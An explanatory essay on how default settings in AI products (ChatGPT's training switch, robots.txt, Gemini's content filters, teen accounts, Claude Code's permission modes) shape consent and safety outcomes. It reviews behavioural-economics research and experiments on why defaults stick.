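# How defaults shape consent and safety settings in AI products

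## What a default is and who sets it in an AI product

A default is the outcome that applies if a person takes no action. AI products have many defaults, including whose words train the next model, what a filter blocks, what a teenager can see and what a program may do without asking. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use a person's conversations to train its models. It is on by default for personal accounts with the Free, Plus or Pro plan, according to OpenAI's help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

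Users' ordinary chats stay available for training unless they opt out in the settings. Opting out is easy for a person who knows about the switch. They open the account menu, go to Settings and then Data controls, turn the switch off, and press Done. Their chat history is kept. But opting out covers less than the label suggests. Voice mode has its own control, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has another for the extra material it draws from a user's programming environment. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down can still send the entire conversation into training. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out applies only to new conversations, so a person who finds the switch after a year may already have contributed a year of chats.

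### Opt-out, opt-in and the price of refusing

The ChatGPT switch follows an opt-out rule, under which the company uses the data, or runs the feature, unless the person refuses. Under an opt-in rule, the company does neither unless the person agrees. OpenAI applies both rules to much the same kind of text, depending on the customer. It does not train on what businesses type into ChatGPT Enterprise, or on what passes through its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model), unless the organisation chooses to share that data, either across the whole organisation or project by project.

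An active choice avoids presuming either answer, because the person must pick an option before going on and none is preselected. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains since July 2025 whether to block AI crawlers. That is an active choice if neither answer is preselected and the owner cannot skip the question. Even then, there is usually a default for people who close the window before answering.

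The opt-out burden is the time, steps and knowledge it takes to refuse, plus the features a user loses by refusing. Opting out through the ChatGPT switch takes few steps and removes almost no features, so most of the burden is knowledge. The user has to know that the switch exists, that voice and Codex have separate settings, and that giving a thumbs up can allow training again. The written terms don't make this easy to find out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined six large American developers, all of which appeared to train on chats by default, and found OpenAI's terms on the subject spread over at least six separate policies.

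A burden judged too heavy is usually called sludge. The legal scholar Sunstein defines sludge in *Sludge Audits* (2020) as "excessive or unjustified frictions", with paperwork as the standard case. The economist Richard Thaler used the word more broadly in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) for "nudging for evil", which means using the design tools that help people choose well to harm them instead. Newall objects in *What is sludge?* that Sunstein's definition is too narrow, since a firm can misuse social influence as easily as friction, and adds that sludge in Sunstein's sense sometimes helps people by slowing down an impulsive act. The narrower definition is more useful for AI products, provided it covers only friction that makes it harder for people to do what they want. A confirmation box before an irreversible deletion is therefore not sludge for the many people who want it there.

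A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into a choice they would not otherwise make, usually to the firm's benefit. It need not involve friction. For example, showing "yes" as a large coloured button and "no" as a faint grey link adds no time to either choice. A default can be part of a dark pattern, as when a firm ticks a consent box in advance and puts it where few people look. But a default on its own is neither sludge (needless friction) nor a trick, because every product has to do something when the user hasn't expressed a preference.

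### Four other settings

Training data comes from web pages as well as conversations, and for web pages the default depends on a file named robots.txt. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, and robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a site that names crawlers and lists what each may fetch. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the internet standard for these files, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The file therefore can't stop a crawler that ignores it. If the file is missing, or no rule in it matches the crawler, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. But if a server error keeps the crawler from reading the file, the standard requires it to treat the whole site as closed. In the European Union, the absence of a rule can matter legally, because the law permits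 text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means". Lawenda explains that this reservation is usually a line in robots.txt or a tag in the page.

A content filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that blocks prompts or answers rated above a set threshold. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes the filters for Gemini, Google's family of models. They cover four main categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. For each category, the classifier rates how likely a text is to belong there and how severe the harm would be, on a scale of negligible, low, medium and high. A business that builds an app on Gemini picks the level at which blocking starts. It can also turn off the blocking and keep the ratings for its own moderation, or switch off the filter,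 which stops both the blocking and the ratings.

A teenager's account sets many defaults at once. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of the product in which protections against content about self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sex are on from the start. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A user's defaults therefore depend partly on an estimate, and an adult wrongly estimated to be under 18 has to verify their age to leave the teen version. Parents can link their own account to a teenager's and adjust some settings, and OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the defaults. "Reduce sensitive content" and the data-sharing setting "Improve the model for everyone" both start on, while quiet hours, which block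 access at set times, start off.

Agents are AI systems that act as well as answer, and a permission prompt asks a person to approve an agent's next action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In Manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. A typical prompt shows the command that runs a project's tests and asks "Do you want to proceed?" In Anthropic's example, the options are yes, yes without asking again about commands of this kind, yes with a switch to auto mode, and no. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks some, such as those that go beyond what the person requested. Earlier versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode, but current ones start in auto mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS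 Code. Manual mode is still named "default" in the configuration files.

### What is not a default

Some rules in AI products are fixed. Google describes its core protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, as always active, and app builders cannot modify or disable them. OpenAI also sets fixed rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or outside business can override, from defaults, which it calls "overridable starting points". Some defaults are easier to override than others. A user can change the model's tone just by writing in a certain way, but the model should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if explicitly instructed.

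The distinction between a default and a fixed rule matters for consent as well as for safety. King and colleagues found that some of the six developers train on chats and offer no way to refuse. "Trains by default" is a generous description of a rule users can't change, and their going along with it doesn't show what they wanted. ChatGPT's training setting is adjustable but has a small fixed exception. Some users have access to Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, and OpenAI may use content from their Daybreak sessions to improve its models even when the training switch is off.

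A locked setting is one that only someone else can change. While the accounts are linked, a teenager can see the settings a parent has chosen but cannot change them. "Reduce sensitive content" is therefore a default for the parent but a lock for the teenager. The lock is a soft one because either of them can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. Workplace locks are firmer. An administrator can disable Claude Code's auto mode in managed settings that employees cannot override, and a programmer who then explicitly requests auto mode when launching a session gets Manual mode instead.

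### From developer to user

Four parties can influence a setting in an AI product. The model developer trains the model and ships it with initial values. A deployer, meaning a business that builds a product on another company's model, can change some of them. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", which can be confusing because OpenAI is itself a model developer.) An administrator or parent sets values for a group. The user comes last and starts with whatever values the others have left in place.

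For Gemini's filters, Google decides which categories exist and what the thresholds mean. The app builder then sets a threshold in the app's code, and users cannot change it unless the builder has added a way to do so. Two apps on the same model can therefore block different things, and their users have no obvious way to tell whether Google or the builder set the limit.

Claude Code has a more complex order of precedence. A session started in a terminal uses the mode typed at launch, if there is one. Otherwise it uses the mode in a settings file, and a project or organisation file overrides the programmer's own. If none of these sets a mode, Anthropic's built-in default applies. When Anthropic changed that default from Manual to auto, the change therefore affected people who had never set a mode, and they saw a notice the first time it applied. Programmers with a different mode saved in their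 own settings kept it, though on some plans Claude Code asks them once whether they want to switch. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in Manual.

Users also set defaults for themselves. When a programmer answers a prompt about a test command with "yes, and don't ask again," Claude Code saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project until someone deletes it.

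On the web, it can be hard to tell who set a default. Most site owners do not write their own robots.txt; the shop platform, hosting company or content management system behind the site generates it. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, blocks AI robots in robots.txt unless the merchant chooses to admit them. Squarespace, a website builder, allows them unless the owner opts out. A shop whose owner has never thought about AI training therefore refuses it on IdoSell but allows it on Squarespace. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. A crawler that reads robots.txt cannot reliably distinguish the platform's decision from a deliberate refusal by the owner.

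### The question

How far would outcomes differ if the developer had chosen the other default, and would that difference reflect what people want?

The size of the difference has a name, the default effect, measured in percentage points: the share of people with an outcome when it is the default, minus the share with the same outcome when it is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 users share their chats when sharing starts on, and 20 of every 100 share when it starts off. The default effect is 70 points. If nobody goes against the default out of sheer contrariness, the hundred users divide as follows:

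- 20 share under either rule.
- 10 refuse under either rule.
- 70 end up wherever the developer put them.

The 30 people who pick the same option whichever one is the default are consistent choosers. Their behaviour is decent evidence of what they want, and in this example they favour sharing by two to one. That ratio may be a poor guide to the other 70, because people who look for a privacy switch may well care more about privacy, or know more about software, than people who don't.

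A fair comparison also has to keep everything else the same, including the people, the wording and the number of clicks needed to switch in each direction. Comparing OpenAI's consumer and business products does not meet this standard, because their customers, contracts and stakes differ as well as their defaults. Counting people on a single date can also miss part of the effect. A user who refuses after twelve months is counted as a refuser, but OpenAI has already had twelve months of their conversations, which it would not have had under an opt-in rule.

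The default effect is a concern if the 70 who keep whichever setting they are given would refuse to share their conversations once they learned what the switch does. If they do not mind either way, both defaults serve them equally well. A right to opt out does not show which is the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of training. A company can meet that demand in full and still collect the conversations of everyone who never learns the switch exists.

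## Theory: why people keep a default and when they leave it

People may keep a default for very different reasons. Some mean to change the setting but never get round to it, and some don't know it exists. Others assume the company chose the sensible option, or compare both options but consider first what they would lose by switching. Counting how many people kept the default doesn't show why they kept it, but their reasons would affect how they responded if switching were easier or the company less trusted.

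These reasons can overlap. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013), a law review article on defaults that people leave, cites a survey of employees who had stayed in a default retirement plan. About 38% said they never got around to choosing, 28% lacked information about the options, 20% thought their employer had endorsed the default and 19% did not know they could leave it. The fourth cause is hard to detect in a survey, because few people would recognise it in themselves.

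### Effort and delay

Changing a setting takes time and thought, and people put it off even when the gain is worth the effort. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models the effort required as varying over time; it may be lower on a quiet evening than during a busy week, for example. Waiting for an easier time is sensible up to a point. But a person who gives extra weight to the present will repeatedly put off the change and keep the wrong setting for longer than they would have planned.

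The best test of this cause makes switching easier and leaves the default alone. Carroll and colleagues describe such trials with the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. Employees were still left out of the plan by default, but they could now join by signing a prepaid postcard or using a simplified web page. Participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. Some of the increase may have come from implied advice, because the postcard had a savings rate and an investment mix already filled in.

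### Inattention

People who do not know they have a choice keep the default. Inattention is harder to isolate than effort, and a reminder test by Carroll and colleagues shows why. They sent a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. If forgetfulness was keeping these employees out, the 123 who completed the survey should have joined more often afterwards than the 1,380 who did not, most of whom probably never read it. Over the next four months, 3.3% of those who completed it joined, compared with 3.7% of those who did not.

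That is weak evidence against inattention. It rests on four of the 123 people, and employees chose whether to answer. They may also have already known about the plan, unlike someone who has never heard of a setting. The result does suggest that a reminder does little if acting on it is still a chore.

People can also notice a setting and still get it wrong. Willis cites a usability study of tools for blocking online tracking. The participants were well educated and worried about privacy, but none managed to opt out as fully as they wanted, and most thought they had succeeded. In Internet Explorer 9, they switched on "Tracking Protection" without realizing that they also had to build a list of sites to block.

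### The default as advice

A default can look like a recommendation. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. When participants played the policymaker, those willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants inferred that a policymaker who chose that default was more likely to be a donor and to believe that people ought to donate.

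A workplace study by Madrian and Shea, which Carroll and colleagues discuss, does unusually well at separating a default's effect as advice from the effects of effort and inattention. A company began enrolling some employees automatically, with a default investment fund. Employees not covered by the default then moved their own savings towards that fund. Because they had to act to follow the default, laziness cannot explain the change. They did not move towards the default savings rate, perhaps because people have a better idea of how much they can save than of which fund to buy. If so, advice should matter most for settings people find hard to judge, and people surely struggle to judge what happens to a conversation after a company trains on it.

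Willis cites work by Brown and Krishna (2004) showing that consumers often reject a default when they think someone with opposing interests chose it. Whether a default is active or passive may also matter. Tannenbaum, in *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, notes that people stick especially closely to defaults that do something, such as automatic enrolment, and attributes this to the different information that active and passive defaults convey.

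### The default as the point from which losses are felt

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, asked people to imagine that a contractor had finished work on their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. Some were told the bulbs were incandescent, costing $9 for the set, and others that they were efficient fluorescent bulbs, costing $54. The contractor offered to swap them for the other kind with no labour charge. Among people who started with incandescent bulbs, 44% chose incandescent, compared with 20% of those who started with fluorescent bulbs.

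Participants also wrote down their thoughts before choosing. They tended to list points in favour of the installed bulb first, and to list more of them. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people ask themselves about one option at a time and think of more reasons for the one they ask about first, which here is the installed bulb. Neither how easy people found the choice nor whether they thought the contractor wanted a particular answer predicted their choice in this experiment.

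In a third experiment, with 126 people, Dinner and colleagues controlled the order in which participants listed their thoughts. When participants first listed reasons for the installed bulb, the default made a difference of 39 points. When they started with the other bulb, the difference was 7 points, which could easily be chance. So the order of thoughts can cancel a default. This doesn't prove that the default worked through order, since a strong enough push in the other direction might cancel a default that worked some other way. All of this evidence also comes from one hypothetical choice between light bulbs.

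The four causes make different predictions:

| Cause | If the switch becomes easier | If the user distrusts the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and delay | More people leave | Some leave, if distrust makes the change seem worth the trouble |
| Inattention | No change among people who have not noticed the setting | Little change, unless distrust sends people looking |
| Advice | Little change | The default loses its pull and may put people off |
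| Starting point for losses | Little change | Little change, unless distrust alters what people think of first |

If all the causes of the default effect are removed together, the effect should disappear. Willis describes an annuity experiment that came close to removing them all. Leaving the default was free and obvious, and participants had to decide during the session. They had spent no time in the default position and had no reason to read it as advice. The default made little or no difference. Labelling an option "default" seems to have little effect unless people have another reason to keep it.

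People's preferences matter too. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by researchers who reviewed 58 default studies, says defaults should be stronger where people care less, as with search engines, and weaker where they care a lot and disagree, as with the environment.

### A model with two hurdles

Effort and inattention fit into a very simple model. A person changes a setting only if they notice it, which happens with probability a, and if the benefit of the change exceeds its cost, c. For someone who dislikes the default, the chance of leaving is then

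q = a × (the chance that the benefit exceeds c).

In an invented example, 70 of 100 users would prefer to refuse training on their conversations and 30 would prefer to allow it. One user in five notices the setting, and half of those who notice it and want the other option find the change worth the effort. So q is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

- Under an opt-out rule, the 30 who are happy to share do nothing. Of the 70 who would rather refuse, 14 notice the setting and 7 change it. The company gets the conversations of 93.
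- Under an opt-in rule, the 70 do nothing. Of the 30 who would like to share, 6 notice and 3 switch sharing on. The company gets the conversations of 3.

The same people with the same preferences produce 93% sharing under the opt-out rule and 3% under the opt-in rule. This 90-point default effect equals 1 − q and does not depend on their preferences. If r is the proportion who would rather refuse, sharing is 1 − rq under the opt-out rule and (1 − r)q under the opt-in rule, and the difference is 1 − q for any r. This requires people who would rather refuse and people who would rather share to be equally likely to notice and to act, which is a strong assumption when privacy is at stake.

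With the model's numbers, telling people about the switch changes sharing far more than making it easier to use. If the switch became so easy that everyone who noticed it and wanted to change did so, q would rise to 20%, and sharing would be 86% under the opt-out rule and 6% under the opt-in rule. If instead everyone noticed the setting but the effort stayed the same, q would be 50%, and sharing would be 65% under the opt-out rule and 15% under the opt-in rule.

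Advice and loss fit this account less neatly because they change how large the benefit of switching seems, so a person may really want different things under the two defaults. Dinner and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the cause. If effort keeps people on the default, the designer should reduce it. If people read the default as advice, the designer should either endorse the recommendation or say plainly that it isn't one. If the default shapes the preference itself, somebody has to judge which option people will be happier with after living with it.

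### When active choice beats any default

Carroll and colleagues ask which rule a well-meaning planner should pick for people with different needs. In their model, each employee has an ideal savings rate s, which the planner cannot see, and the planner sets one default rate d for everyone. An employee on the wrong rate loses L = κ(s − d)² each period until they switch, where κ is a constant that sets the scale. Doubling the gap between the default and the ideal rate therefore quadruples the loss.

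Someone who acts in any given period with probability p can expect a total loss of

(the average cost when they do act) + L × (1 − p)/p.

The second term is the loss from waiting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a serious procrastinator acts in one month out of twenty, loses the equivalent of one minute's trouble for each month of delay, and needs two minutes to decide when they do act. The expected loss is 2 + 1 × 19, or 21 minutes. If the planner had forced a decision on a random day, the loss might have been ten minutes. Active choice, which Carroll and colleagues call an active decision, is better for this person even though it may come at an inconvenient time.

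Forcing a decision never helps people who do not procrastinate, because they wait only when waiting is worth it. Procrastinators can lose the most when the default is moderately wrong for them, because they leave a badly wrong default at once and lose little by keeping one that is nearly right. The company data fit part of this explanation, since employees who eventually chose higher savings rates, further from the default of zero, tended to enrol sooner.

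The best rule depends on how much people procrastinate and how much their needs differ. With severe procrastination, active choice beats every default. With moderate procrastination, active choice is still best if needs vary widely, but a default in the middle of the range is better if needs are similar. With mild procrastination and varied needs, the best default is off-centre. It suits some people well and is bad enough for others that they change it immediately. A good default therefore doesn't always minimise the number of people who change it.

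Carroll and colleagues also studied a natural experiment. Until November 1997, a large American financial company required new employees to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. It then moved to a telephone system, under which employees who did nothing stayed out. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher among those who had to choose, and savings under the telephone system took about thirty months to catch up. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups joined in different years and the company changed other features of the plan at the same time. Those changes mostly made the plan more attractive to the later group, so the comparison probably understates the effect.

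The case for active choice applies only partly to training consent. People probably disagree about training and put off choosing, and the delay harms them, which favours asking them. But the model assumes that people know their own interests better than the planner does, and Carroll and colleagues prefer a well-chosen default where people lack the knowledge to decide, as with investment funds. If few users understand a question about training, their answers may mean little. The model also assumes a benevolent planner, whereas an AI company that wants the data has a stake in the answer.

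Some settings, such as the blocking thresholds in Gemini's content filters, have ordered levels rather than an on/off switch. For these, Beshears, Mason and Benartzi (2022) advise a planner who wants to raise the average level to find out first how strong the default is. A weak default should be set just above the levels many people would pick if they had to choose, and a strong one well above them. By that logic, a planner who wants stricter filtering could set a much stricter default if app builders rarely change the threshold than if they often do.

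### Slippery defaults

Firms can change how many people notice a setting and how hard the setting is to change, which the explanations so far leave out. Willis calls a default "slippery" if fewer people keep it than its makers intended, and the main example is the default for American bank overdrafts. Since 2010, banks have been allowed to charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases only if the customer has agreed to the overdraft service. Regulators chose this opt-in rule because automatic enrolment in retirement plans had worked well. They particularly wanted to protect people who overdrew often. In 2006, the 14% of customers who overdrew at least five times a year paid over 90% of the fees. The typical debit card overdraft that year was about $20, and the typical fee was $27.

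The methods banks used to get customers to agree closely match the four causes. They reduced the effort to ticking a prepaid card or pressing a button on a cash machine. They got customers' attention with letters, phone calls, staff beside the machines and a screen that blocked online banking until the customer answered yes or no. They also gave their own advice ("The majority of our members prefer having this service"). Because banks were allowed to ask before the rule took effect, they could present agreement as keeping something, as in a flyer with the words "STAY PROTECTED".

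By the end of 2010, 45% of the heaviest overdraft users in a regulator's sample of large banks had agreed to overdraft service. But in a 2012 survey, more than 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a card purchase declined than pay a $35 fee. Sixty percent of customers who said they had signed up did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but there was no such fee. Almost half signed up partly to stop the marketing.

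Some of this evidence comes from consumer groups campaigning against the fees, and Willis warns that reported sign-up rates vary wildly between sources. In the same sample of large banks, only 15% of all accounts had signed up by the end of 2010, so most customers kept the default the law had set. However, most customers never overdraw, and the default held best among these customers, who had little at stake.

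Willis identifies four conditions that make people likely to leave a protective default: a firm strongly opposes it, the firm can reach people while they decide, the decision is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. When nobody opposes the default, confusion and uncertainty make people more likely to keep it, so the outcome depends largely on the firm's motive. For example, American law requires credit card issuers to get a customer's agreement before charging for going over the credit limit, but it also caps those fees. Most issuers did not campaign for customers' agreement because they decided the remaining income was not worth it.

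A firm may not have to persuade anyone to get around a default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) point out in *Rethinking Nudge* that when information is hard to obtain, people may leave a default without understanding it, which they call uninformed opt-out. In an earlier draft, they note that businesses routinely replace the law's default terms with their own standard contract, at no cost to themselves. A firm can also ignore the default. When Microsoft announced that its next browser would ask sites by default not to track users, tracking companies promptly said they would not comply.

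### Why the two defaults are not mirror images

Suppose the company in the invented example could show every user a clear, neutral question about training with two equally easy answers. Everyone would notice it, answering would take almost no effort, and 30% would share, whichever rule had applied before. Sharing would therefore fall from 93% under the opt-out rule but rise from 3% under the opt-in rule. A company that wants the data has a reason to ask only if sharing is off by default; otherwise, it does better to say as little as the law and its reputation allow.

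The company also has a reason to ask less neutrally. Suppose it repeats the request until people agree, and 28 of the 70 who would rather refuse say yes by mistake or to make it stop. Sharing under the opt-in rule rises to 58%, and the default effect shrinks from 90 percentage points to 35. Everyone sharing has clicked "yes", but nearly half would rather not share. Willis (2014) similarly concluded that people are likely to stay too readily with a default that allows web tracking and to give up too easily one that forbids it.

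The asymmetry depends on what the firm wants, so people do not always leave protective defaults. Manufacturers often ship products on their safest settings because injuries bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and an AI company may want a teenager's filters to stay on for the same reason. Users can also have reasons to leave a protective default without a firm pushing them, as when a programmer has to approve every command a coding agent runs.

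The values of a and c in a real setting, and how far a firm has moved them, cannot be derived from the model and have to be measured. A single count is not enough. If 93% of users share under an opt-out rule, it could be that 70% object and a tenth of them act, as in the example, or that only 7% object and all of them act. Even comparing opt-out with opt-in gives only q, which combines noticing the setting with finding the change worthwhile. To separate the two, a researcher would also need to know how many people saw the setting and left it alone.

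## Controlled experiments: how much a default changes choices

Randomly assigning people to different defaults is the cleanest way to measure a default effect. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) did this in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asking 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. Agreement was 48.2% in the group that had to tick a box marked "Notify me about more health surveys" to agree, and 96.3% in the group that had to tick "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys" to refuse.

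That 48-point gap overstates the default effect, because the two groups saw different wording as well as different defaults. Two more groups saw the same sentences with the box already ticked. With "Notify me" ticked in advance, 73.8% agreed. With "Do NOT notify me" ticked in advance, 69.2% agreed by removing the tick. When the wording was the same, the default changed agreement by 26 or 27 points, a little over half of the 48-point gap. Johnson and colleagues suspect that a pre-ticked box also alerts some people that they have a decision to make.

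In a second experiment, 235 people from the same panel saw Yes and No buttons with Yes, No, or neither already selected. People who saw neither selected had to make an active choice to finish the questionnaire. For "Notify me", 59.9% agreed when refusal was the default and 89.2% when consent was. For "Do NOT notify me", the figures were 44.2% and 76.9%. These default effects of 29 and 33 points are imprecise, because each group had only about 39 people and chance alone could move either effect by about 20 points. The negative wording raised agreement by more than 20 points in the tick-box experiment but lowered it by 12 to 18 points in this one.

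A year later, in the best-known experiment on defaults, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and choosing whether to be an organ donor there. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) reports that 82% chose to donate when donation was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to make an active choice.

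Active choice gave results close to the opt-out rule in both studies. When Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose with nothing preselected, 88.5% agreed to "Notify me", almost the same as when consent was the default. The opt-in rule left out many people who would have said yes if required to answer, while the opt-out rule signed up few who would have said no. This pattern cannot be assumed to hold for AI training. If most users would refuse when asked, the opt-out rule would be the one that departs from their answers. Johnson and colleagues noted that their own participants had volunteered for a survey and mostly liked the idea of doing more surveys.

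### The same experiments with more people

Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated both studies with 1,920 Americans after publicly registering their analysis plan. The organ donation effect shrank from 40 percentage points to 11. The effect on consent to be contacted disappeared, with 60.5% agreeing under the opt-out rule and 61.1% under the opt-in rule. Splitting the second result by wording shows an odd pattern.

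| Question and study | Opt-in | Active choice | Opt-out | Default effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein | 42% | 79% | 82% | 40 |
| Organ donation, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 62.5% | 69.7% | 73.5% | 11 |
| "Notify me", Johnson and colleagues | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 29.3 |
| "Notify me", Chandrashekar and colleagues | 88.6% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 4.5 |
| "Do NOT notify me", Johnson and colleagues | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% | 32.7 |
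| "Do NOT notify me", Chandrashekar and colleagues | 33.6% | 25.3% | 27.6% | −6 |

In the new study, about 92% agreed when the sentence was positive and 29% when it was negative. People probably misread the question, since one word is unlikely to have changed so many people's wishes. Just above the buttons was a question about whether they would be interested in hearing about other surveys. Someone who was interested could easily click Yes without noticing that the line below read "Do NOT notify me", which made Yes a refusal.

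Half the sample also answered a question offering more information about organ donation, and their answers fit this explanation. Most people apparently didn't want the information, since about 75% clicked No when the wording was "Send me more information". But 65% also clicked No when it was "Do NOT send me more information", and so signed up to receive it.

If that reading is right, the negative rows for the new study are weak evidence about defaults. The positive row isn't decisive either, because nearly nine in ten people agreed even under the opt-in rule, so the default could add little. Chandrashekar and colleagues offer other explanations, including the small original samples and a change in how people feel about online surveys. The 63-point gap from wording is still larger than any default effect in the table. A company that words a privacy switch negatively could record the opposite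 of what many users want, whichever position the switch starts in.

### The average of 58 results

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out condition with an opt-in one, and the average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The statistic d is the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely individuals differ from one another. If employees' savings rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, for example, a d of 0.68 means that the default raises the average rate by about 2.7 points. Using d lets researchers put a study of savings rates in the same average as a study of yes-or-no choices. For yes-or-no choices, the usual formula is

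d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂,

where p₁ is the share who choose the option under the opt-out rule and p₂ the share under the opt-in rule. A d of 0.68 could mean a rise from 33% to 67%, or from 5% to 29%. The original organ donation result works out at about 0.86 and the repeat at about 0.24. Across the 38 sets of results with yes-or-no outcomes, the average default effect was 27 points.

The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one case. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a reversal. Chance differences between the samples of people account for only about 2% of the variation. White and colleagues cite one reversal in which 75% of parents accepted the HPV vaccine for their sons under the opt-in rule, but only 52% did under the opt-out rule.

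Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in decisions about buying products or services and apparently smaller ones in environmental decisions. They detected no difference between field and laboratory studies, between online and offline studies, or between studies with and without real money at stake.

Two trained coders also rated how far each design made the default seem like advice, the easy option or the existing state of affairs. Higher ratings for advice and for the existing state of affairs predicted larger effects, but higher ratings for ease did not. Effort may still matter, because few of the experiments made opting out much harder in one condition than in another, and easier enrolment has raised participation in retirement plans. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast the experiments with Chile, where refusing to be an organ donor once took a tick on a form and later took a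 notarised statement. The effort of opting out probably varies more among AI products than it did in the experiments, as it did in Chile. The ratings also reflect only the coders' judgments, since nobody asked the participants what they thought of the designs.

Together, these factors left most of the variation unexplained, so designers have to test a new default to know what it will do.

### Whether the published averages are too high

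Journals tend to publish striking results and reject dull ones, so an average of published studies may exaggerate the effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias. Their method estimated that eight studies were missing, but unexpectedly these were studies with larger effects, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. Perhaps researchers don't bother to write up another demonstration of a widely accepted effect. The team acknowledges, though, that such methods can mislead when results differ as much as these do, so the check is not very reassuring.

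A sharper dispute followed over nudges in general. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them, and a default is one kind. Mertens and colleagues (2022) reported an average effect of d = 0.43 across more than 200 studies and acknowledged moderate publication bias. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) argued that after correcting for this bias, "no evidence for the effectiveness of nudges remains". Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), including Daniel Goldstein of the organ donation experiment, drew a similarly sceptical conclusion from the same data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*.

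Corrections like these depend on assumptions about which studies went unpublished. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided this problem by obtaining the results of all 126 trials, including failures, run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for government. The trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, a later check on the government trials, points out that this comparison assumes no selective reporting on the government side. That assumption is reasonable because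 DellaVigna and Linos had the full record of trials.

None of this gives a corrected figure for defaults. The 1.4 points is an average across everything the nudge units tried, so one type of nudge could still have a large effect. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* also says that particular nudges may work very well even if nudging in general does not. A 2023 review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, put defaults at d = 0.58, but from only 14 effects and with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. For a choice that would otherwise split people evenly, that interval covers effects from under 10 points to nearly 50.

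The evidence still supports the claim that defaults change choices, but it seems much less certain that they typically do so by 27 or 40 points. For a clearly displayed question that takes one click to answer, the 11-point effect in the large repeat of the organ donation experiment is a safer starting estimate, though it comes from a single hypothetical scenario.

### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues thought time might explain some of the variation. In their experiments, American participants chose whether to give a children's cancer charity an extra 10 cents they had earned. The donation was real in some versions and imaginary in others. The default was donating for half of the participants and keeping the money for the other half.

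The largest experiment by White and colleagues was preregistered and had 637 participants. Among people with unlimited time to decide, 66% donated when donating was the default and 64% when it was not. Among people given two seconds, the default changed the donation rate by 46 percentage points if they knew about the limit and 65 points if they did not. Pooling all their studies, which included 2,359 people, White and colleagues estimate a default effect of 45 points under the two-second limit and 10 points without it.

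The two-second result seems to reflect a lack of time to act more than a change in how people decide. In one of the experiments, people under the limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with hardly any spread, so most of them seem to have run out of time before they could change the default. That would also explain why the effect was larger among people who didn't know they were being timed. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that people are about as susceptible to nudges when they deliberate as when they act automatically. White and colleagues' results need not conflict with that if their short limit mainly stopped people from acting.

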